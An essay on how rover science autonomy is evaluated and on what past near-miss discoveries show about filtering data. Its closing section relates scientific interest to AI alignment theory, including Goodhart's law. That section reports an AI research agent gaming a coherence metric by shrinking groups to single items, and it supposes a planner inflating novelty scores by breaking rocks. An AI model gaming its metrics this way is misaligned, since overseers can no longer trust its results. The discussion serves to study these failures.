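A program can agree with geologists more closely than they agree with one another. Suppose each geologist's rating of a picture is the sum of a part that all geologists share and an independent personal part, and that both parts vary equally from picture to picture. Any two geologists' ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. A program that captured the shared part exactly would have a correlation of 0.71 with each geologist, because its ratings would contain no personal part. In this case, a program that had reached only 0.5 could still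 be improved.

### Kendall's W

When several people rank the same items, Kendall's *W* gives a single number for their agreement. If *m* people rank *n* items, each item has a total, which is the sum of the ranks it received. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every item has the same rank total. In this example, three geologists rank four images, with 1 as the highest priority.

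| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Geologist B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Geologist C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The average total is 7.5, so *S* is 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 9, and *W* is (12 × 9)/(9 × 60) = 0.2. Image 2 has the best average rank, although only geologist B put it first.

A *W* of 0.2 indicates less agreement than the average for three people ranking at random, which is 0.33. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which here is −0.2. The pairs differ widely, however. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, while C's ranking has a correlation of −0.8 with A's and −0.6 with B's. If A and B are looking for mineral veins and C is looking for meteorites, all three could be perfectly reliable judges.

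### Why geologists rank pictures differently

Scientists with different questions want different measurements. Doran and colleagues write that science objectives determine both what makes a region interesting and how a rover should sample it. Depending on the question, a geologist might want laser shots across a rock's layers, along a vein or on widely separated outcrops. If engineers collect labels by asking geologists only which picture is most interesting, each geologist has to choose a scientific question to judge by, and the engineers won't know which one.

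Two geologists can also agree that a rock is interesting but disagree about whether it is worth a day's work. *Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon* (Yingst, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field test in New Mexico in which scientists worked as if they were directing a rover. They gave a dark layer at the top of a hill low priority because they would have needed slow, close observations to tell it from the layer below. A geologist who ranked pictures of the hill without considering time might have ranked that layer highly.

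Training affects what people notice. For the trials of the Zoë rover, Noe Dobrea and colleagues chose scientists for their expertise with particular instruments as well as their background in geology, and gave each instrument its own lead. Yingst and colleagues moved people between teams from one test day to the next to reduce any bias from their specialities.

Scientists also agree more on some judgements than on others. A citizen-science project asked planetary scientists and novices to compare pairs of Mars pictures taken at different times. The two groups did not differ significantly in which pictures they marked as changed. Naming the kind of change was harder, and the scientists agreed more about dust devil tracks, slope streaks and impact craters than about other features. Ranking pictures by interest requires both this kind of interpretation and a preference, so it probably produces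 even more disagreement.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments, like the geologist who preferred random sets of images to the ones he had chosen a year earlier. A team can measure this by asking the same person to rank the same pictures twice, some weeks apart. If a geologist's two rankings correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 with a colleague's ranking is little evidence that the two geologists really differ.

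### What pictures hide from the people who label them

Geologists may all agree about a rover's pictures and still be wrong, because the pictures can miss things they would notice on foot. The New Mexico test compared working from pictures with working on foot at Cerro de Santa Clara, the eroded core of an old volcano. Two scientists, called the Science Team, sat at a base camp and directed a field assistant who acted as the rover. They could use only the pictures they requested, which usually arrived about five minutes later. Two other geologists, called the Tiger Team, studied the site in the ordinary way, with hand lenses and a rock hammer.

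The basalt there contains many xenoliths, in this case pieces of the Earth's mantle that rising magma carried up. At its first stop, the Tiger Team walked around a two-metre boulder, examined it at several heights and found xenoliths. The Science Team had pictures of the same boulder, down to hand-lens scale, but reported no xenoliths in it.

At the next stop, the Science Team's picture of loose stones showed dark fragments with pale and green spots, which the scientists took for gas bubbles that had filled with minerals. They recognised the spots as xenoliths only when they went back to the picture after seeing clearer examples later in the traverse. They also realised they were sitting a metre from a 7-centimetre xenolith, which they had to ignore because it wasn't on the rover's route.

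Haste partly caused the near miss. The Science Team chose its six stops early and never changed them. Pictures arrived too quickly for a long debate, so the scientists relied on instinct about what looked interesting from a distance. Yingst and colleagues think the Tiger Team did better partly because it could pick up samples and turn them over. But it also had more time to think and could observe while walking between stops. A rover team might gain some of that advantage by planning differently.

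The Tiger Team made mistakes too. It rejected the idea that a mound of sandstone had slid down from the cliffs, though X-ray analysis later supported that idea, and it probably mistook calcite for gypsum. Its two geologists also disagreed about how the dark layer at the top of the hill had formed. According to Yingst and colleagues, this disagreement, not a lack of information, kept the team from reaching a conclusion. Engineers who used the Tiger Team's notes as reference labels would have better labels than the Science Team could supply, but they would still have to choose between the two geologists' explanations of the dark layer.

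The main test took one day at one site, with two scientists on each team, so it can't provide an error rate for rover work. A later comparison in Iceland is consistent with its result. AAS Nova's *Identifying Rocks* describes how Yingst and others studied a 60-metre-high outcrop that may resemble the layered rocks in Jezero crater. Both teams planned their work from aerial photographs. Two rover team members at the outcrop then took the measurements their colleagues elsewhere requested.

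The rover team could usually tell volcanic material from sedimentary, but the field team was more accurate and gave more detail. This may be because the field team could follow layers along the outcrop and look at them from several distances, which showed how large a feature was and whether it continued.

Most reference labels for Mars software come from people looking at rover pictures, so they contain these errors too. If the Science Team had labelled its picture of spotted stones on first sight, software that correctly flagged the stones as xenoliths would have been marked wrong. Castaño and colleagues had a check that isn't available on Mars, because their scientists had visited the site as well as studied the pictures. Those scientists considered the petrified wood, which the novelty score ranked highly, one of the most important rocks in the set.

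### People and software on the same ground

The Zoë trials in Arizona let people and software direct the same rover in turn. In the human-directed runs, a team of five scientists who had never visited the sites chose stops that would sample as many of the mapped rock and mineral units as possible. In the rover-directed runs, the software chose the most uncertain place nearby. Noe Dobrea and colleagues gave both kinds of run the same start and end points and the same number of stops and contact measurements. To keep human bias out of the rover's runs, they fixed its contact target at 20 centimetres in front of the vehicle, although in that first season the scientists could also request other targets.

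Covering many units and reducing uncertainty are different objectives, so the two routes could differ even if both the people and the software chose well. The trial also had no second group of scientists directing the rover independently over the same ground, so there is no measure of how much two competent teams would differ. Without that measure, no one can say whether Zoë's choices differed unusually from the scientists'.

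The comparison was harder to interpret in the second season, in Utah, because the scientists could suggest stops in advance and the rover gave priority to any suggestion within 50 metres. The scientists therefore partly determined the rover's route.

### How mission teams settle on a plan

Mission teams usually reach a plan by talking. The sociologist Janet Vertesi, who spent years observing NASA's spacecraft teams, describes in *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) how the scientists working with Spirit and Opportunity discussed the latest pictures and one another's requests until they had a plan that the whole team could accept. In *Shaping Science* (2020), she compares two missions that organised their scientists differently and finds that a team's organisation affects the science it produces. The same scientists might therefore set different priorities for a spacecraft under a different procedure.

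Geologists who rank pictures of rocks for a test never have to decide when to leave a site, which is one of the most important decisions on a rover mission. Yingst and colleagues distinguish two patterns in the work of Spirit and Opportunity. On the way to a distant goal, a rover might stop for three to five sols to examine a few targets. At a feature of high scientific value, it might stay for 25 to 40. While Spirit was climbing the Columbia Hills, the team left many sites before it had done all the science it wanted.

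Zoë's scientists planned on a shared online map. Any of them could mark a proposed stop, and the others saw the marker immediately. Such markers record disagreements before anyone has settled them, while the final list of stops doesn't show who wanted something else or why.

A team loses more of this information if it turns its agreement into one target signature. Suppose one geologist wants pale veins with a brightness of 0.9 and another wants dark rocks with a brightness of 0.1, in case one is a meteorite. If the team enters the average, 0.5, and the software ranks rocks by their distance from that value, the rover will measure a mid-grey rock that neither geologist wanted. A weighted sum has a similar problem, because equal preferences for bright and dark rocks cancel out, so brightness has no effect on the choice.

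A set of weights also cannot encode conditions or promises. Scientists might agree to measure layers until they have three good examples and then switch to veins. One might give up a measurement today because the rover will pass the same rock again on Thursday. The AEGIS team can reflect such agreements by sending a new signature with each day's commands, but an explorer out of contact for weeks would keep using the old one.

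### One person's labels

When one person supplies all the labels, a test can't separate the software's mistakes from the labeller's. Suppose a person and a program are each right 90% of the time about whether a picture shows layers, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the program will seem less accurate than it is. A perfect program would score 90%, while one that had learned to copy the labeller's mistakes could score 100%.

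Labellers can help by recording how sure they are. Castano and colleagues tested the cloud detector for Spirit and Opportunity on 210 pictures from Opportunity that a scientist had labelled. The detector gave 11 false alarms and missed 3 clouds, for an accuracy of about 93%. The scientist had marked all three missed clouds as only possible. If none of them was real, the detector made 11 mistakes and its accuracy was about 95%.

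Whether a rock is "interesting" also depends on the labeller's preferences, while whether a cloud is present is a matter of fact. The comparison of novelty scores on Curiosity's pictures used one person's labels, and the methods' results were so close that a second labeller who disagreed about a few rocks could have changed which method came first.

Using several labellers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In the earlier example of shared and personal ratings, one geologist's ratings correlate at 0.71 with the shared part, and the average of three geologists' ratings correlates at 0.87. This is an improvement only if the personal parts are errors. If they come from different scientific questions, averaging removes what each geologist was trying to find. Small personal preferences remained even among mathematicians, who shared most of the predictable part of their choices.

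A better test would keep each person's labels separate and record the question that person had in mind. Engineers could then report, for example, that a program's choices match the labels of people looking for veins but not those of people looking for meteorites. The notes Castaño and colleagues collected with each ranking would make this possible, if the geologists wrote down their real reasons.

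### Combining rankings

A rover still needs a single ranking to act on, and the method of combining scientists' rankings can change the result. In the example with geologists A, B and C, adding up the ranks puts image 2 first and leaves images 1 and 3 tied. Without image 4, the totals for images 1, 2 and 3 become 6, 5 and 7, so image 1 moves ahead of image 3 even though each geologist still ranks those two in the same order. Counting only first choices leaves images 1, 2 and 3 tied.

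Comparing the images two at a time avoids this dependence on image 4. Most of the geologists prefer image 2 to each of the others, image 1 to images 3 and 4, and image 3 to image 4. The combined order is 2, 1, 3, 4, which is the same as geologist B's ranking. But majority preferences don't always produce an order. If three people rank three images as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, most of them prefer image 1 to image 2, image 2 to image 3, and image 3 to image 1.

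Suppose the rover can send two of the four images. Under the majority order, it would send images 2 and 1, which are the top two choices of A and B but the bottom two of C. If C is looking for something different, the team could reserve one place for C's objective and one for the objective A and B share. The rover could then send images 2 and 3, giving B and C their first choices and A a second choice. A rover that can measure only one target at each stop could alternate between objectives, as long as its software kept count of the measurements made for each.

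A team has to agree on the shares before it can reserve places. Relative shares may be enough, since the scientists in the Atacama trial gave those but wouldn't give exact ones.

The software also needs a rule for unused shares. If half the measurements are reserved for possible meteorites and the rover finds none all week, it could save those measurements for later or give them to another objective. Without such a rule or a minimum score, it would spend half its measurements on whichever ordinary rocks looked most like meteorites.

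## Discoveries that were missed or nearly missed

Reserved places and target signatures protect only objectives that someone on the team has thought of. Explorers have also found things that nobody had asked for but scientists valued highly. In several of these cases, people nearly overlooked the evidence, and the records are detailed enough to work out which methods would have caught it or discarded it.

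### Petrified wood in Arizona

In August 2002, about fifty Mars scientists at JPL spent ten days directing the FIDO test rover at an undisclosed site in the Arizona desert. One of its pictures included a piece of petrified wood, which the geologists never identified. Castaño and colleagues ran their prioritisation software on 25 pictures from the test. One of its novelty-scoring methods, which learns a boundary around familiar rocks, ranked the picture with the wood sixth. Six pictures chosen at random would have included it 24% of the time.

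This comparison slightly overstates the software's performance. The cutoff of six is the picture's own rank, so a rover with room for only five pictures would have missed the wood. Castaño and colleagues also used three novelty scores but report the wood's rank for only one. If all three had ranked the pictures randomly and independently, at least one would have put the wood in the top six 56% of the time (1 − 0.76³). The real scores probably overlap, so the chance would be between 24%, the figure for a single score, and 56%. A picture's rank also depends on its single most novel rock, so a picture with many rocks has more chances to rank high.

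The case shows that a formula with no information about wood or fossils can give priority to something that trained people overlooked. It can't show how often this happens, because Castaño and colleagues don't give the ranks of the other rocks that scientists considered important. Sending the picture would not have been enough, because someone still had to recognise wood in it without being able to pick the object up. The software could have helped with that only by marking the rock it had ranked highly.

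### Bright ground that looked familiar

By early 2007 one of the Spirit rover's six wheels had jammed, so the rover drove backwards and dragged the wheel through the soil. On 29 March, according to NASA's *Silica-Rich Soil Found by Spirit*, the wheel dug up a patch of bright ground. The team had seen bright soil in the tracks before, and most of it was rich in sulfur. Steven Ruff, who ran the rover's infrared spectrometer, recalls in Arizona State University's *Mars rover finds Yellowstone-like hot spring deposits* that the team at first thought this patch was more sulfate.

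Ruff had already seen hints of silica in some dusty outcrops nearby. On 20 April the team pointed the spectrometer at the trench and got a clear silica spectrum, so they drove the rover back. On 8 and 9 May an X-ray instrument on the rover's arm found that the soil was about 90% silica. *Detection of Silica-Rich Deposits on Mars* (Squyres, Arvidson and colleagues, 2008) gives a maximum of 91% by weight. Ruff says that on Earth only hot water reacting with rock concentrates silica like this, which points to hot springs or steam vents where microbes could have lived.

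Spirit had worked within about 50 metres of the patch for more than 18 months, according to JPL, and the team had examined dozens of disturbed soils without finding silica. The main obstacle was that silica and sulfate both look bright in pictures, so a signature for bright ground would have selected the trench along with every patch of sulfate. The trench would probably have received a low novelty score based on pictures, since the record already contained many bright tracks. It would have received a high score based on infrared spectra, but someone would first have had to aim the spectrometer at it.

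Dust on the outcrops also limited what the sensor could detect. Once the team knew what to look for, it found silica in outcrops up to 50 metres from Home Plate, the volcanic feature beside which the Mars rover Spirit had spent the winter.

A filter could have removed the trench before any software scored it. The AEGIS team counted targets in Opportunity's wheel tracks as false results, and masking the tracks would have been a natural fix. Choosing targets by expected information gain might also have missed the trench. If 24 disturbed patches had contained no silica, a simple estimate would give the next one a 1 in 26 chance of containing it, and a rover looking for the most informative target could easily have gone elsewhere.

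Curiosity's best-known accidental discovery was probably less of a near miss. On 30 May 2024 the rover drove over a rock and cracked it open, exposing yellow crystals that turned out to be the first elemental sulfur found on Mars. JPL's *NASA’s Curiosity Rover Discovers a Surprise in a Martian Rock* (2024) describes the scientists as stunned. They had found plenty of sulfur on Mars before, but almost always in compounds such as sulfates.

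The team's plans from that week suggest that it would have found the sulfur anyway. *Sols 4199-4201* (Minitti, 2024) describes a plan from 28 May, two days before the accident, that already included two targets with smooth white stones and a drive to a spot with more rocks of mixed colours. *Sols 4202-4204* (Innanen, 2024) reports that the light-toned rocks were getting most of the attention on 31 May, at a stop where the team planned two close-up measurements and three laser targets. The planners may have seen the broken rock by then, so the earlier plan is better evidence. *UNB researchers contribute to discovery of native sulfur on Mars* (University of New Brunswick, 2026) also describes the bright rocks as standing out from their surroundings, during a campaign in a canyon that scientists had made a priority long before the rover landed.

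The rover also had instruments that could identify the sulfur without breaking any rocks. *Elemental sulphur deposit and its related enrichments as viewed by Chemcam* (Forni, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports laser readings from thirteen light-toned blocks. The readings showed nearly pure sulfur after the first five shots, which sampled the dust on top. AEGIS, with its usual preference for bright targets, could therefore have led to the discovery, as long as the laser fired more than five times at a point. A size filter might have prevented it, because the stones are fist-sized, according to WashU's *Pristine sulfur preserves a snapshot of ancient Mars*. The stones also crush so easily that a rover crossing the field was likely to break one eventually.

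### Data collected for another purpose

Voyager 1 passed Jupiter on 5 March 1979 and sent back about 15,000 high-resolution pictures for science. Its engineers planned another 93 for navigation, each showing at least one moon against background stars. The exposures had to be long enough to record faint stars, so three of the four largest moons were two to four times overexposed.

Morabito (2012), in *Discovery of Volcanic Activity on Io*, recounts processing one of the navigation images on 9 March, as the engineer in charge of them. It showed the moon Io as a thin crescent, which made it almost useless for finding the moon's centre, but she processed it anyway because she didn't want to leave a job undone. When she stretched the contrast in one quarter of the frame to find a faint star, a large crescent-shaped mark appeared beside the moon.

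Morabito's colleague Steve Synnott worked out that if the mark in the picture were a moon, it would be about 1,000 kilometres across, and astronomers on Earth would already have discovered it. He ruled out a moon and dismissed the picture, but Morabito kept investigating. A camera specialist ruled out a fault in the camera. The dark part of the mark was as bright as the dark side of Io, which suggested that the same light fell on both. She estimated the mark's position as 248 degrees longitude and −34 degrees latitude, close to a heart-shaped feature on Io at 250 and −30. The mark was a volcanic plume about 250 kilometres high, the first evidence of active volcanism beyond Earth.

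The objective for this picture was navigation, which required only the positions of the stars and the moon's centre. Software that measured those positions on board and sent only the numbers would have met this objective but discarded the plume. The camera was able to record the plume, and the long exposure may have helped because the plume was so faint.

A prediction-error score would probably have caught the plume. Morabito's system already drew a circle where Io should be and small boxes for the stars, so a program could have flagged any large bright area outside them. The same program would have raised other alarms that morning. One star was far from its box because the camera had taken the picture 38 seconds early, and the previous frame contained no moon.

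An explorer that tested hypotheses could have found the plume on purpose. On 2 March Stanton Peale and two colleagues had predicted in an article that tidal forces had melted much of Io's interior, and that Voyager's pictures might show the effects. The navigators didn't connect the article with their pictures until 9 March, when Synnott happened to have lunch with people who were discussing it. The timing mattered because Voyager 2 was due at Jupiter in less than four months and its team could still change the plan to concentrate on Io. Morabito notes that the next opportunity would have come 16 years later, with the Galileo spacecraft.

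Volunteers, not software, drew attention to a strange star in data from NASA's Kepler telescope, also because the software's objective was too narrow. Kepler measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars over four years, and its software searched for small dips that repeat at regular intervals, as they do when a planet crosses its star. Volunteers in the Planet Hunters project looked at graphs of the same data and noticed that one star, KIC 8462852, dimmed at irregular intervals by as much as 22%. A planet the size of Jupiter would block only about 1% of the light from a star like the Sun. Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues described the star in 2016, and dust is now the leading explanation for the dimming.

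The sensor recorded the dips clearly, and the features needed to detect them, such as depth and irregularity, are easy to compute. A novelty score would have had a good chance of finding the star. A rule that kept only regular dips would have discarded the star's data, including the evidence that the rule was too strict. Astronomers could correct the omission because Kepler had sent the star's brightness measurements to Earth whether or not they showed signs of a planet.

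### Readings that software marked as doubtful

The ozone hole over Antarctica is the usual example of a discovery lost to a data filter. In the popular version, told in Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists told their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when they rechecked the record after British scientists announced the ozone loss in 1985. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits repeating this story many times before checking it.

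Bhartia and McPeters, two of the NASA scientists involved, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They say the software compared each reading with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered total ozone from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them as suspect but did not delete them. According to Gavin, it flagged readings below 180 units.

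| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Jonathan Shanklin of the British team writes to NASA about readings near 200 units at Halley Bay, Antarctica |
| June 1984 | NASA processes the satellite data from September and October 1983 and finds very low ozone values |
| October 1984 | New data from the South Pole station agree with the satellite |
| December 1984 | The NASA team submits a summary of its results to a conference |
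| May 1985 | The British team publishes its paper |
| August 1985 | The NASA team shows its map of the hole at the conference in Prague |

Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. They are defending their own team, but the conference summary predates the British paper, so NASA's scientists can't have learned of the low values from that paper. Joe Farman, who led the British work, was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin's article, he says NASA was flagging about 70% of its October data and nobody was looking at the flagged data, though he adds that "at least they didn't delete it".

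Several other problems contributed to the delay. Data processing ran about nine months behind the satellite. Shanklin's letter went to a NASA centre that measured ozone from balloons and rockets but did not manage the satellite instruments. The most damaging mistake was at the trusted reference station at the South Pole, where operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. When the satellite team checked its low readings against the station's, the station's values were normal, about twice as high. The operators withdrew those values in 1986.

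Gavin therefore blames poor communication and isolated research groups more than the algorithm. The filter still provided a useful warning, because a sudden jump in the number of flagged readings is a sign that something has changed. A novelty score would also have ranked the readings high, but it would have done the same for readings from a failing instrument. Instrument failure was a reasonable suspicion because the satellite was well past its one-year design life. The team later reprocessed the suspect readings with better profiles, which would have been impossible if the satellite had deleted them before transmission.

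### Misses that leave no record

In all of these cases, the data reached Earth and someone kept them. Another result from Spirit depended on this even more. JPL's *NASA Rover Finds Clue to Mars' Past and Environment for Life* (2010) reports that scientists had used data the rover collected in late 2005 to confirm a mineral from a wet, non-acidic past in an outcrop called Comanche. If the rover had sent only a label for the most likely mineral, nobody could have done the later analysis.

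Known near misses are a biased sample because they include only what someone eventually caught. With five such cases, the data could have held five important finds or five hundred. Observations that software discards on board are missing from the sample, so the fact that we know of no famous discovery lost this way is no evidence that onboard selection is safe. People also remember the crushed rock and not the plan to measure the white stones around it, perhaps because accidents make good stories.

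Even with data on Earth, it is hard to establish what people overlooked. Two accounts of missed evidence for eruptions on Io would mean little if Morabito had not found a volcanic plume there herself. She heard that the processing specified for Voyager's science pictures had removed such evidence, but she has no confirmation of this. Dave Pieri, then a doctoral candidate, told her that he had spotted signs of an eruption in a science picture and that a scientist had explained them away.

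This bias also prevents a fair comparison between people and software. The list of near misses favours human curiosity because people had to notice each item for it to be on the list. A list of AEGIS's lucky finds, such as the rock with record chlorine, would favour software for the same reason. To compare people and software fairly, a team needs observations for which it knows, or can estimate, how many important things there were to find.

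### Tests that could measure misses

Researchers can test the software on a known discovery by giving it only the archived data from before the discovery, fixing its settings, and checking whether it would have selected the right observation. Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues made a similar comparison with Curiosity's iron meteorites, where the greyscale image and the outlining step were more at fault than the scores. The test is too easy if the researchers choose the features after learning what the discovery looks like, so someone who doesn't know the answer should choose them.

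Daniel Giles and Lucianne Walkowicz used Kepler's irregular star in a similar way in 2019. Their software grouped similar stars and marked those outside the dense groups. It picked up the star's unusual behaviour while marking fewer than 4% of the stars in each three-month batch of data. That is a good result for a method that wasn't designed around this star, but 4% of 150,000 stars is 6,000 for people to look through.

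Replays work less well for decisions about what to measure. Suppose a team replays Spirit's drive and the software ignores the white trench in favour of a rock that the rover never measured. The archive can't show whether that rock would have been a better choice. The team can count the known discoveries that the software would have missed, but not any new ones it would have made.

When testers plant the targets, they can tell whether the software missed any. JPL's OASIS team planted white rocks in the Mars Yard, but its software had instructions to look for them, so the test measured detection rather than discovery. For a better test, one group could hide a fossil or a meteorite on the route, and another could prepare the software without knowing what to expect. The Arizona test worked like this by chance, with wood that was already there.

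Engineers can also plant signals in data to measure how often their software misses them. Kepler's scientists added artificial planetary dips in brightness to real measurements and counted how many their software recovered. They needed the resulting miss rate to estimate how common planets are. The test could not have given a miss rate for irregular stars, because nobody had thought of planting signals like theirs.

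The most direct way to check whether an explorer is discarding interesting data is to have it send back a random sample of what it rejects. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider discard the data from most particle collisions almost immediately, but they record a small random share of all collisions regardless of what they contain. A spacecraft could reserve a fixed part of its downlink for a similar random sample.

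Suppose an explorer takes 10,000 pictures and can send 1,000, including 50 chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject. If 0.5% of the rejected pictures are interesting, the sample has a 22% chance of including at least one. Over ten such batches, the chance rises to 92%. If all 500 sampled pictures are uninteresting, the team can be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of the rejects are interesting, which could still mean more than 500 interesting pictures among some 90,000. The sample is useful for measuring a high rate of misses, but a single extraordinary picture among the rejects would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of being chosen.

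An explorer could send a larger sample of the data it rejects by compressing it, as in the summary images in which scientists found the swimmers at Mono Lake. It could also count how many observations it rejected for each reason and send those counts, which would take almost no bandwidth. A sudden rise in one count would give people a reason to ask for examples before the software deleted the rest.

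Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they failed to see would also work on an image archive. Two people search the same pictures separately. If one finds 12 interesting things, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that everything is equally easy to find. If both people notice bright rocks and overlook dark ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Replacing one person with a novelty score would probably reduce this problem, because the two searches would be more likely to miss different things.

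### The cost of false alarms

A team can reduce misses by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but it will then get more false alarms. The following example uses illustrative rates and assumes that one scene in 1,000 contains an important discovery.

| Threshold | Ordinary scenes flagged | Discoveries caught | False alarms per discovery caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 95% | 210 |
| Medium | 5% | 80% | 62 |
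| High | 1% | 50% | 20 |

Whether 62 false alarms are too many depends on what the explorer does about each one. If it only adds a small picture to the downlink, the burden is minor. Following up the silica took 17 sols, from the infrared reading to the contact measurement. At that rate, 62 false alarms would take more than 1,000 sols, nearly as long as Spirit had been on Mars when its wheel exposed the trench.

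Spirit's team saved time by checking from a distance before driving back. If a distant reading eliminated 95% of the false alarms in the example, about three would remain for each discovery flagged, or some 50 sols of follow-up. The check has to measure something different from what triggered the alarm. Another picture of the trench would have shown the same bright soil, whereas the infrared spectrum distinguished silica from sulfate.

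Every check can also reject a real discovery. If the distant reading confirmed 90% of real discoveries, the share caught at the medium threshold would fall from 80% to 72%. The ozone team's check did worse because it compared a correct satellite reading with an incorrect ground reading. The team recovered from the mistake because it kept its data and checked again in October 1984. A rover that drops a target after one negative reading and drives on usually cannot check it again.

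## Scientific interest as a problem of specifying human values

Scientists valued the silica, the volcanic plume and the sulfur once they understood what they had found, but no explorer's instructions had described them. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, face a broader version of this problem, because people can often recognise a good outcome more easily than they can define it. Their theories explain some of what goes wrong on a rover.

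### Recognising a rock without a rule

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi notes that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how. He argues that recognition is similar, since any description of a friend's face would usually fit millions of other people. British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Students learn to identify insects or diseases by practising under a teacher, because a textbook's list of signs isn't enough.

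Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on the details while paying attention to the whole. If they concentrate on one detail, it looks different and stops working as a clue. They can also be wrong about which details they use. In one experiment he cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. A geologist who says she chose a rock for its colour could be mistaken in the same way, and an engineer who believed her would then weight the wrong feature.

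Some tacit knowledge can become explicit. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify parts of a skill. Commoncog describes the sociologist Harry Collins's later view that people can put some kinds of tacit knowledge into words with enough time and effort. Researchers often need weeks or months to do this for one kind of expertise, according to Commoncog. The FOLD score turned layering into a number, but it can't determine when layers matter.

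If nobody can write a formula for scientific interest, scientists can point to examples, as Smith and colleagues recommended after their trial in the Atacama. Polanyi warns that the learner still has to work out what the examples mean. *Envisioning the outcrop* makes a similar point about fieldwork, where marks on a rock gain meaning when a geologist sees them as something. A geology student can draw on what she knows about how rocks form, while a rover has only its feature vector.

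Tacit knowledge doesn't explain every badly stated priority. A longer interview with the Atacama scientists might have corrected their quartz threshold, but no interview could have produced a signature for the Martian blueberries, because nobody knew about them yet.

### Goodhart's law with a dozen rocks

A team that can't state exactly what it wants has to use a proxy, and selecting by that proxy can make it a worse guide to the goal. This is Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Selection alone can produce the first two. The causal variant requires an intervention that changes the system, and the adversarial variant requires another agent with different goals.

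*Regressional* Goodhart affects every imperfect score, because choosing a high score also selects for errors that raised it. Suppose a rock's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 12 rocks, the most valuable has an average value of 1.63, while the highest-scoring has an average score of 2.30 but an average value of only 1.15. Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, and stronger selection still helps, since the average value of the highest-scoring rock rises to 2.72 with 10,000 rocks.

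*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because the discount for each score can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The discount matters most when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a distant rock scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and a nearby one scores 2 with an error variance of ⅓. If true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the discounted scores are 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 and 2/(1 + ⅓) = 1.5, so the rover should measure the nearby rock.

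*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between score and goal breaks down. Novelty scores have this problem when they rank artefacts, such as several rocks merged into one outline, above real rocks. Suppose one outline in 50 is a worthless artefact that outscores every real rock. Having more candidates then makes the result worse, because the rover wastes its measurement if even one of them is an artefact. The chance of this is 22% for a picture with 12 candidates and 98% for one with 200.

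The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how often a score contains very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

Testing a score on typical rocks doesn't show how accurate it is for the rocks it ranks highest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between an error that is small on tested examples and one that has a known limit for every available option. If a score is within 0.1 of the true value for every rock in view, the top-scoring rock can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. An average error of 0.1 on a test set doesn't guarantee this.

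*Causal* Goodhart is possible when the rover can alter what it will observe. Drill holes, broken rocks and fresh wheel tracks can look novel, so a planner that maximised novelty could raise its score by making more of them. The problem can't arise when software only ranks a fixed list of rocks, because ranking doesn't change them.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar failure in an AI research agent that could change the system it was measuring. The agent had to organise items into a hierarchy of groups, and it improved the coherence score by making the groups smaller until many at the deeper levels held a single item. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria. AEGIS can't add rocks to a picture to improve its results, but software that could adjust its own outline finder to get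 higher scores would be much closer to the research agent's position.

On a rover mission, *adversarial* Goodhart could come from people, though not from the rocks, which have no goals. If several instrument teams share a priority list, each has a reason to overstate the value of its own observations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments on language models were not expected to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models of the time were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies.

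### The stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence about what its designers want. They assume that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If *s* is the stated objective, *w* a possible true one and *M* the situations the designers considered, then:

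*P*(*s* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β*V*(*w*, *s*, *M*))

*V* is the average value, judged by *w*, of what the robot does in *M* when it follows *s*. The number β sets how good the designers are at choosing objectives. At 0, their choice provides no information, and at high values they almost always choose well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

*P*(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(β*V*(*w*, *s*, *M*)) / *Z*(*w*)

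*Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β*V*) over every objective the designers could have written. Calculating it exactly requires working out how the robot would behave under each one, so the researchers approximate it.

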